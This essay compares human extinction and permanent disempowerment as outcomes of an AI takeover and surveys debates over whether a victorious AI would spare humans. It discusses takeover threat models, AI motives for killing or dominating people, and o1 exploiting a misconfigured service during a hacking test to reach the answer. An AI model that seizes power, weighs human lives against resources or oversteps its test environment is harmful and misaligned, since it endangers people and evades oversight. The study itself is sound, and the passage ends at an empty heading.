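# Human Extinction and Human Disempowerment as Outcomes of Advanced AI

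## What extinction and disempowerment mean

Human extinction and human disempowerment are two ways in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity's control over its own future. Extinction is the death of every human, leaving no human successors that people would accept as a continuation of humanity. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over resources and the course of civilization, whether or not humans survive. It is permanent when humanity has no realistic way to regain that influence. Either could follow an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Discussions of AI risk often treat the two as one danger because, in some of the best-known arguments, they happen together. But they would differ considerably for the people who lived through them, and an argument that one is likely may give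 little reason to expect the other.

In one possible future, AI systems take over the world's factories, power stations and laboratories and cover the land with machinery until the planet can no longer support people. The last human dies a few decades from now, and the machines go on building. In another, the AI systems take over the same facilities but leave one region alone, where a few million people live. These people are healthy and well fed, and they marry and raise children. But they may not leave, and they have no say in where the boundary runs, how large their population may grow or what the machines do with the rest of the planet. A remnant is a population that survives without power because the AI systems in control allow or maintain it. Its keeper is the AI system or systems whose choices determine whether it survives.

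### Alive or dead, in control or not

Survival and control are separate questions, and together they give four combinations.

| | Humans in control | Humans not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans alive** | Roughly the present world, and the future most people hope for | The reserve, and any other remnant |
| **No humans alive** | At most, machines that carry out a plan the dead left behind | Extinction |

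The bottom-left box, where humans are extinct but still in control, is the odd one. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, allows in a footnote that humans might draw up a plan which AI systems carry out after humans are gone, and that in a sense humanity would still be directing civilization. This is like the influence a person has through a will, and it is hard to call it control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that anyone in control must be able to revise goals as circumstances change, and they give an entity that ceases to exist as an example of complete failure to set goals. Extinct humans could not change their plan if it went wrong, so extinction also means loss of control, and the box is empty or very nearly so.

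Humans can be disempowered without going extinct, like the people in the reserve, who have lost control but are alive. Loss of control may still make a later extinction more likely, because the survivors would depend on the choices of whatever controls them. Bales points out that today, people who care whether humanity continues make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and that a civilization run by AI systems without that concern would lack this safeguard.

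### Existential risk and where a remnant falls

Extinction and disempowerment both fall under the wider category of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). Besides death, his examples of terminal outcomes include permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and he defined it as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, an outcome could be existential even if humans survived, for example if they lived comfortably but were permanently confined to a reserve.

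Bostrom's 2013 revision added two qualifications: the extinction had to be premature, and the lost potential had to be potential for desirable development. The word "premature" addresses a problem with the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is just the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, so on that definition an existential catastrophe is certain, even if it comes after a billion good years. The philosopher Greaves raises this problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and also objects that the simplest definition leaves out the reserve.

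In the 2002 paper Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes with memorable names:

- A *bang* is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, by accident or by intent.
- A *crunch* leaves human life going in some form but permanently stops humanity from becoming "posthuman", that is, from growing into a civilization with capacities far beyond present ones.
- A *shriek* is a posthuman civilization that realizes only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
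- A *whimper* is a posthuman civilization that drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in minute amounts.

The reserve fits best as a crunch, because human life continues but its development has stopped for good. Someone who regards the keeper's own civilization as a kind of posthumanity could instead classify it as a shriek or a whimper, depending on what the machines do with the rest of the universe. The future in which everyone dies doesn't fit neatly either. Bostrom's list of bangs includes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Under the literal wording, intelligent life from Earth has not died out, since the calculator is intelligent and comes from Earth. Presumably Bostrom did not think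 the calculator continued anything worth continuing, but his wording doesn't state that value judgement.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia. A human remnant living on a reserve belongs under unrecoverable dystopia, although the word "dystopia" fits poorly when the residents are healthy and mostly content. If they also have no industry or science and can never rebuild them, the reserve is an unrecoverable collapse as well.

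All these schemes share the idea of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys or drastically and permanently reduces the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is one kind. Calling a remnant an existential catastrophe therefore implies that the good lives inside the boundary have little value compared with what humanity could otherwise have done with the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Philosophers dispute whether disempowerment always loses that much value. The claim that extinction always does gets less attention, but it is also an assumption. Bostrom acknowledges that his definition of a bang presupposes that existence is no worse than non-existence.

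### Three forms of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" is ambiguous because "power" has more than one meaning. Bales shows that one argument for human disempowerment uses "power" in two different senses. The argument is that when one party gains power another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so humans will lose it.

*Power over* someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. When it is illegitimate, one party's gain is necessarily another's loss. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and everyone can gain it at once. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This thesis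 concerns *power to*, so it does not follow that humans will end up with less power. That conclusion needs further argument, which Bales provides separately for three forms of human disempowerment.

*Domination* occurs when one agent holds illegitimate power over another. In an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, a good basketball coach decides how each player trains and where each one plays, but nobody would say that the coach disempowers the players, because the coach acts with the team's consent and for its benefit. AI systems that forced people to work in mines and power plants would clearly dominate them. According to Bales, an AI system might acquire power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival.

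Both motives depend on a fairly narrow range of AI capability, which Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A system must be strong enough to overpower humans, but not so strong that it has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their resistance. Bales leaves open whether this range exists. If AI capabilities grow more or less continuously, systems should pass through it at some point, but any system able to subdue humanity might already have no use for humans. The case for domination is also most straightforward if force works better than trade, which is far from obvious. Even the winner of a war suffers losses. Humans under attack would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several systems were competing, humans might find allies among them.

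Some philosophers hold that being able to control others illegitimately is a form of domination, even if nobody ever uses that ability. Bales thinks that domination in this sense would follow fairly directly once AI systems held the main sources of military and economic power, so he focuses on whether they would actively exercise control, which is less certain.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build a flourishing everyday life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and families, and doing things they find meaningful. It can happen without anyone giving humans orders, for example if AI systems acquire so much farmland, water and generating capacity that too little remains for people to live on. This could happen even if humans were neither useful nor threatening, so the argument does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. It does require AI systems with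 broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that apply over long periods and at large scale. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, with a system whose goal is to advise on one particular trade within the next minute. The first could always use more resources, while the second needs hardly any. The exception is that a great many systems with modest goals, if outside human control, could together use up what people need. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly scoped goals.

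*Disenfranchisement* is the extent to which humanity as a whole lacks influence over the decisions that shape civilization. AI systems might disenfranchise humanity by taking power over people, or by leaving them too few resources to build a civilization worth having. Disenfranchisement could also result from scale alone. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources, and a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would run their own planet but have no say in nearly everything else. This outcome requires AI systems to have goals broad enough to motivate taking a galaxy, and some reason to spare Earth. They might have a minimal concern for human flourishing, or they might fear human weapons that could survive a first strike and were destructive enough to make taking the planet not worth the risk. Here Bales relaxes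 the assumption, which he makes elsewhere in the paper, that AI goals include no respect for human flourishing. Most scenarios in which a remnant of humanity survives require either the same change or a deterrent.

By these distinctions, the reserve's residents are not incapacitated, since within its boundary they eat well, love whom they like and fill their days as they choose. But they are about as thoroughly disenfranchised as living people could be. Whether they are dominated is harder to judge. On one view that Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. A keeper that fences people in to protect its own factories would then dominate them, while one that does so out of care might not. On another view, power is not domination if it in fact benefits the people subject to it, so neither keeper would dominate residents who benefit from the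 reserve. Bales thinks that power which merely happens to benefit people is still domination, and that its harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

A remnant of humanity held in a labour camp under AI guards would suffer all three forms. The humans who keep Earth while AI systems fill the galaxy would suffer only disenfranchisement, and they would still have everything that humans have ever had. Bales does not insist on using the word "disempowerment" for this second case. He thinks whether it counts depends partly on how bad the situation is, which in turn depends on whether the AI civilization is morally good and on whether morality demands that vast resources go to moral ends whenever they can. He adds that once AI systems with moral status exist in large numbers, it might be just for them to have more influence than humans, but it would not follow that people should choose to create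 them.

According to Bales, the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems that are much more capable than humans, have very broad goals, and pursue power without limit. He finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if we assume that AI will have these traits, but in 2024 he judged the arguments for that assumption speculative.

### Endpoints, and how they overlap

None of Bales's three forms has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines three endpoints that are all permanent. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that the capacity needed for a viable human civilization is permanently lost, although people may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and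 every realistic means of regaining it, which could happen amid material prosperity. If AI systems ruled people harshly for a century and then withdrew, leaving them able to rebuild, at least one of Bales's forms, domination, would have occurred, but none of the three endpoints would have.

The scheme describes a future along the dimensions of biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency. Civilizational capacity helps tell remnants apart. Two reserves might have the same population and be equally powerless, but one might consist of farming villages and the other of cities with universities and laboratories. The reserve with cities would plausibly have a better chance of recovering power if its keeper failed, so its disempowerment might not be permanent.

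The three endpoints can occur together, so probability estimates must account for the overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of agency as a broad event that may overlap with extinction, and disempowerment with survivors as its distinct non-extinction form. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction has a probability of 5% and permanent loss of agency has a probability of 12%, which includes every case of extinction. Leaving collapse aside, the chance of at least one of the two is 12%, and the chance of disempowerment with survivors is 7%. Adding the two figures gives 17%, which counts extinction twice. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each (0.95 × 0.88) gives an 84% chance of avoiding both and a risk of about 16%, which is also wrong because the events are not independent.

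Extinction and permanent disempowerment also require different arguments. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI-driven process that wrecked global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left. An argument for extinction is incomplete without that mechanism. Evidence that the survivors have lost their influence is not enough to establish permanent disempowerment, which also requires a reason they could never recover it.

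### Control as setting and getting goals

Many writers on AI risk use the term "loss of control" instead of "disempowerment", usually to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues object that people care about whether they can still get what they want, such as a reliable food supply, and that losing control of a machine matters mainly to the extent that it affects this. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

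On this account, control requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, maintain a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in their environment. The parts of the system they rely on must also pursue reasonably compatible goals. Disruption alone can make any of these four conditions fail, even if no AI gains control of anything. Control is also always relative to who has it and at what level. When the Titanic sank, its captain lost control of his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and missed their arrival date but still achieved their higher goals of staying alive and reaching America.

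Under this definition, a resident of the reserve controls a good deal of her own life, because she can succeed or fail by her own efforts when she sets out to learn the cello or win over a neighbour. Chin and colleagues say that humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. Likewise, if the keeper delivers food regardless of what the residents do, they do not control their food supply, however reliable it is. Humanity as a whole has little control, because the residents cannot see most of what happens beyond the boundary, cannot act on it, and could not withstand the keeper if its goals came to conflict with theirs.

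The definition's breadth is both a strength and a weakness. It covers a skidding truck and a company whose customer service got worse after it replaced staff with AI. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in this sense is old and common, and add that it often does no harm. A broken thermostat, for example, does not necessarily leave a building's occupants freezing. Disempowerment in the sense relevant to humanity's future is a narrow case of loss of control, in which the entity is humanity, the goals are its highest ones, and the loss is lasting.

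Some critics argue that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. They have a point if control means deliberate steering. Chin and colleagues themselves describe humanity as having no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, with goals that emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. But Bales's disenfranchisement relies on a weaker notion of control, which requires only that processes in which humans play a central part, however muddled, shape what happens. Such processes exist today, but in the reserve their influence stops at the boundary.

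### Hard cases

**Permanence.** People living through a loss of power cannot observe that it is permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as a horrible but endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that a loss is permanent. They say a claim of permanence must explain why recovery is no longer possible. Bales mentions one way that humans might recover. A system could subdue them while they were useful or dangerous to it, then leave them alone once it had grown enough that they were neither. Or suppose a keeper intends to hand the Earth back after three hundred years. Recovery is then possible, but it depends on the keeper's plans, because the residents cannot bring it about themselves. Whether a remnant's loss of power is permanent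 therefore depends largely on how stable the keeper's goals are and whether anything could displace it.

**Voluntary delegation.** People delegate decisions to machines every day without permanently losing anything. Sienicki and Sienicki judge delegation by whether people can still, in practice, challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangement. People may keep formal authority without keeping these abilities. For example, a parliament might keep passing budgets that no member understood and that no ministry could draft without the AI system that wrote them. Many small, reasonable delegations could together lead to such a state, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

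In the sharper version, humanity makes a single irrevocable choice by voting, fairly and by a large majority, to put AI systems in charge forever. This is not an AI takeover, because nobody seized anything and the vote was itself an exercise of control. But the voters' grandchildren will have no control, so humanity is permanently disempowered even though the first generation consented. That consent bears only on whether the outcome was wrong. The case is not wholly fanciful, since Chin and colleagues describe a growing current of "AI successionists", who are open to digital successors taking humanity's place.

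**Uploaded minds.** An upload is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. If everyone uploaded and no biological human remained, humanity would be extinct by the strict biological definition. It might not be extinct by the definition that asks whether there are successors people would accept as a continuation. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it also ends humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward must define continuity and revise the classification. There is no agreed test of continuity, and no agreement on whether it is people before the change or the uploads after it whose acceptance counts. Even if uploads counted as survival, they might not control their own future. Uploads running on the computers of a keeper who could pause or alter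 them at will would be a remnant, more exposed than people behind a fence.

Over many generations, people might alter their bodies and minds so much that no biologist would call their descendants *Homo sapiens*. The species would then be extinct by the strict biological definition, but few people would call this a catastrophe if humans had freely chosen each step. But their choices might not be free. Bales notes that AI systems could shape what humans want and believe, and so steer civilization indirectly while humans appeared to make the decisions. He does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. If an AI system talked a population into its own replacement, that population would have decided its future only in a limited sense.

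**A small group that rules through AI.** A few people could use obedient AI systems to seize power over everyone else. This would not be an AI takeover, because the systems would be doing what their controllers intend. In Bales's terms, the species would not be disenfranchised either, since he counts even the dictatorial whims of a single human as human influence over civilization. Yet he also describes such a seizure of power as the disempowerment of all other humans. The first description applies to the species and the second to most of its members, which is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control. For nearly everyone alive, life under such a group could be much like life under a keeper. But human rulers have human interests and will presumably want some human future, if only their own. Their position also depends on the AI systems' obedience. If the systems took power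 for themselves, the case would become an AI takeover, and the former rulers would be among the disempowered.

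## Would an AI that took over leave humans alive?

Whether anyone survives an AI takeover depends on what the AI systems in control want and on how much they would give up by leaving people alive. The main writers on the question expect that an AI that cared nothing for humans, and had no outside reason to spare them, would end up killing everyone. They also mostly accept that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. They disagree heatedly about how likely the AI is to have some small reason to spare them.

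### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. He imagines an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans and can better achieve its goals with more matter and energy. Such an AI would have a use for the energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. If he is right, the AI could gain that energy only once, and it would be tiny compared with the Sun's output, but the AI could use both sources as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

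The AI could also kill people indirectly. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole energy output. If the AI built one around the Sun and let no sunlight through to Earth, the planet would freeze.

Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival even if the people were not. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. One commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, using an amount of energy that is not large compared with what people's own bodies use. If so, a secure AI with even a weak reason to keep people alive could manage the danger, though an AI with no such reason would still choose whichever option took fewer resources.

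The usual argument that people could save themselves by trading with such an AI relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

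The example assumes that both countries continue to exist. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania and put the land to better use, the arithmetic would give it no reason to trade instead. Trade would protect humans only if they could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what the AI wants than its own machines could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. Soares makes the same point about human bodies, arguing that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

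### What sparing the sunlight would cost

Yudkowsky was answering a popular argument that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AI systems would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. He starts with the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is the first area divided by the second, or (r/2d)². With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, r/2d is about 2.13 × 10⁻⁵, and its square is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little under half a billionth.

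Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth with the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune. He puts the fortune at $170 billion, so the share is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but the stranger should not expect it. Likewise, an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted. Letting sunlight reach Earth would not be a reason to leave the hole unless the AI cared about something there.

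The figure of half a billionth is for a hole that moves with Earth. If the collectors cannot keep out of Earth's light as the planet moves, the AI has to leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. The gap is as wide as Earth appears from the Sun, which is 2r/d, or about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians. A thin band around the middle of a sphere covers a fraction of the surface equal to half its width in radians, so the gap takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. That is over 90,000 times the area of the moving hole, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million. Both fractions are calculated as if the Sun were a point. Because the Sun is far wider than Earth, collectors close to it would have to leave a wider gap to give Earth full daylight, although collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the planet.

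But people could survive on much less sunlight than Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that all living people need 800 gigawatts, which is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune is a small fraction of a cent. This estimate omits the large energy losses in growing food, but an AI that wanted people alive and did not care about forests or oceans could still sustain them on far less than the equivalent of $77.

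All of this matters only if some AI wants all of the Sun's energy, which Yudkowsky expects. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and he argues that training on hard problems makes systems persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a test of its hacking skills, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control service, started a new copy of the broken target and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that is not lazy, because that could take the least effort. He adds that an AI with a hundred different goals would want all of the Sun's energy if more energy always helped it achieve even one of them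 slightly better.

The o1 episode is good evidence that training can make a system persist within a task, but much weaker evidence that the system would seek unlimited energy after finishing it. Still, with many developers building many systems, Earth would be safe by default only if none of them sought it.

Yudkowsky himself insists that the comparison with Arnault also proves less than it may seem to. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, so what happens to the $77 depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. The sunlight calculation therefore refutes the claim that humans are safe because space is big, but it doesn't show that an AI would not want to keep them alive.

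### Slight care

In the comments under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. But he thinks Soares does a bad job of explaining why the probability isn't 1%, because Soares never says how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

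Keeping humans alive would set the AI back mostly by delaying it. An AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, which Christiano considers both more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the planet livable would slow the AI by something closer to a month than a year. Its expansion into space would continue for billions of years, and a month is about one twelve-billionth of a billion years.

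This is a fraction of everything the AI could ever reach, while Yudkowsky's half a billionth is a fraction of one star's output. The difference matters for the permanent gap along Earth's orbit, which seems like a large loss when the Sun is the AI's only large source of power. But the Milky Way alone has about a hundred billion stars. An AI that expected to reach them could give humans the entire Sun and lose only a tiny share of its eventual resources, if it was willing to wait.

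When keeping humans alive takes so few resources, an AI that cares about them only slightly may spare them. Slight care here means a willingness to use perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to preserve them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would lack any such motive. A faint preference for human death would also outweigh the resources at stake.

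Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates the resources an AI would need to keep humans alive in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published in September 2025. Preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while machines boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared only very slightly about humans might therefore choose one of the options that take fewer resources, so human survival could mean a few billion people in sealed buildings on a ruined planet.

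A serious objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans without giving them even a small share of its resources. Suppose it slightly prefers a universe with humans in it but mostly wants as much computation as possible. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, so the AI compares a living humanity with what a galaxy of computers could do, and it chooses the computers every time. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. On this view, slight care saves people only if the AI's other desires have diminishing returns, or if caring makes it willing to give up some share of its resources however large they grow.

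The reply is that people often care in this second way. Someone with broadly utilitarian views, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, would probably still refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. They would refuse because those people already exist and do not want to die, and the size of the gain would make little difference. The dispute is mainly about whether AI systems would have motives like this, and showing that an AI would give up little by sparing humans cannot settle it.

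Slight care could also exist and fail. Greenblatt lists several ways:

- The AI might be impatient. If it discounted the future at 5% a year, a month's delay would cost it about 0.4% of what it valued, which is about four million times a billionth.
- Several AI systems might be racing each other to expand and be unable to agree to slow down, so that any one of them that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources.
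- The AI might simply never get round to it. Human organizations are bad at tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, and AI systems might be too.

He adds that impatience can also protect humans. An impatient AI gains less from a takeover, because the rewards are worth much less to it by the time it wins, and it has more reason to accept a deal from humans beforehand.

### Likelier reasons for killing

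Christiano thinks a wholly indifferent AI could kill people, but he considers other causes more likely. He thinks the most likely is war between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total resources that AI systems eventually get, but it can greatly change which systems get them. In a war, people might be in the way of something that one side urgently needed.

He also worries about what weaker systems might do during the takeover. They might threaten mass killing to make humans back down, and carry out the threat. Or they might kill humans because they had no other way to be sure that humans were harmless. An AI might also have desires that conflict with human survival but have little to do with maximizing resources. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be unwilling to delay colonizing space, or just dislike humans.

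Soares replies that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If one system wins quickly and completely, killing people does little for its security, and their survival depends mostly on whether it cares about them. But if many roughly equal systems take power slowly, even those that want humans to live may be unable to spare the resources. Other commenters doubt that a single system would win, and one argues that several AI systems could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

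On Christiano's view, an AI's slight care for humans protects them less than his estimate of the resources needed to spare them might suggest. If an AI would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, that motive would not stop it from killing them to avoid losing a war.

### Where care or payment might come from

An AI that took over might care about people, because AI systems learn from human writing, much of which is about wanting people to live and get what they want. Companies then train the systems further to be helpful and considerate. People's concern for weak and useless creatures arose as a by-product of evolution, so a process that rewards considerate behaviour probably has at least some chance of producing something similar. The chance is higher if AI preferences turn out to be messy, because a mind with many loosely connected desires is more likely to have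 one that concerns people than a mind with a single clear goal.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this. It argues that picking up preferences from whatever one encounters looks like a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and a tribal past, and that an AI that did come to care about people would probably stop once it began to reflect on and modify itself. If AI systems build successors in competition with one another, those that devote no resources to humans may also displace those that do. But this selection pressure is weak if caring for humans takes only a billionth of an AI's resources. An AI that cared about humans could also compete as hard as the others for as long as necessary and act on its concern later, if any humans were left.

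There is little evidence on either side. Humans are the only example of a mind at this level, and they show some kindness to the powerless. One example is not enough to tell how often other processes would produce such kindness, but it is some evidence that it isn't very unlikely.

**Trade with aliens.** An AI spreading through space might meet other civilizations, or AI systems they built. If some of these would pay for living humans, or for records from which humans could be recreated, an AI that did not care about people would have a commercial reason to keep one or the other. Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them, but he does not think this is what people are hoping for when they ask why an AI would kill them. Storing records would also take fewer resources than keeping people alive, so the AI could kill everyone and keep only the records, from which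 aliens might later recreate people in something like a zoo. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the saving would be small in absolute terms, since both options take so few resources.

A further objection, from a commenter on Greenblatt's notes, is that the alien buyers would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, not just kind in general. Otherwise, creating a trillion other happy beings could make up for the loss. Greenblatt's case needs only a small fraction of aliens to feel this way and to spend a non-trivial part of their wealth on keeping humans alive.

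**Bargains across possible worlds.** An AI that took over might spare humans as part of an acausal trade. In such a trade, two parties who can never communicate each predict how the other reasons, and each does something the other wants because it expects the other to reciprocate. Suppose reality contains many versions of history, as it does on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and humanity kept control of its AI in some of them. Those humans could devote some resources to whatever a victorious AI elsewhere would want, on condition that such AIs spare the humans they defeat. An AI that worked out that this offer existed might accept it. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), needs no explicit offer. An agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar reasoners choose elsewhere, and it cooperates because its cooperation suggests that they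 cooperate too.

Soares says that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. A more specific objection is that if humanity loses to AI in nearly every version of history, the few versions where it wins have little to offer. Even if those winners have plenty of resources, they can support more flourishing people in their own world, where they don't have to compensate a hostile AI. The AI also has to reason in a way that takes distant compensation seriously. Defenders again reply that humanity would be asking for very little. Securing half the universe would require offering a great deal in return, but a few eccentric benefactors may be enough to secure a billionth of it.

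**Simulations.** People who survived could also run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have just taken over, and reward the ones that treat their simulated humans well. A real AI that had just taken over could not rule out being in one of these simulations. David Matolcsi defends a version of this plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and to a passage in the book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom calls it "anthropic capture".

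Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a simulation where it would be rewarded for sparing humans, and that the reward would be worth 1% of everything it would own if its victory were real. The expected gain from sparing them is then one hundred-millionth of what it would own. If sparing them would use up a billionth, the expected gain is ten times the loss. Sparing them stops being worthwhile once the AI's estimate of the chance falls below one in ten million.

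A superintelligence might put the probability that it is in a simulation well below that. The real universe contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it could, and an AI could look for signs of this, for example by solving problems that require a huge amount of computation. It would also need a reason to expect simulators to reward mercy to humans rather than skill in pursuing its own goals, or anything else they liked. If rewards for different behaviour are about equally likely, they cancel out. The plan also requires surviving humans to actually run the simulations and deliver the rewards. Its one advantage over trade with aliens, as a reason for hope, is that people can decide now to do their part. But the answer depends entirely on the numbers in the bet, which nobody has measured.

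### Care for something that is not quite us

Soares disagrees with Christiano most strongly about what an AI would care about, if it cared. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans. He predicts that it would then build an optimized version of whatever it liked without preserving the originals, which he counts as killing everyone. He compares this to people with unlimited power, who might preserve the environment but end the suffering of wild animals and change other things to their taste. An AI that preserved humanity in this way would end up with a facsimile.

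In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the same point by supposing that an AI did want "free people getting what they want" and would spend a billionth of the universe on it. Its other preferences would still influence how it did so, much as even keen conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from the wild. The AI could also interpret the phrase in many ways. It might grant every wish immediately, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let people change, but nudge each change towards its own tastes. Or it might decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to show how wide the range is, and do not predict any of them. On another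 page of the supplement, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they are similarly pessimistic about humans being kept as curiosities or relics.

This argument is strongest for an AI that wants the world to contain things of a certain human-like type, because existing people are unlikely to be the best possible examples of that type. It is weaker for an AI that wants to respect the beings it finds. Someone who sees that their help horrifies another creature will normally stop and try something else. An AI with even a crude version of this habit could learn, without solving any deep problem about human values, that people don't want it to kill or rewrite them. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems trained on human culture might pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other minds. That respect would give an AI a reason to leave existing humans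 alone, though not a reason to create humans.

Soares can reply that people may not object until it is too late. They could agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have refused at the outset. Humans would then have descendants of some kind, and the question would be whether these altered humans have survived in a way that matters.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as death. Soares said he could not confidently rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. In his post he argued only that an AI utterly indifferent to people would kill them, and he accepted that showing AI systems will be indifferent requires a further argument. But he thinks it unlikely that people will survive, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, and this conflicts with Christiano's forecast however death is defined.

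### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

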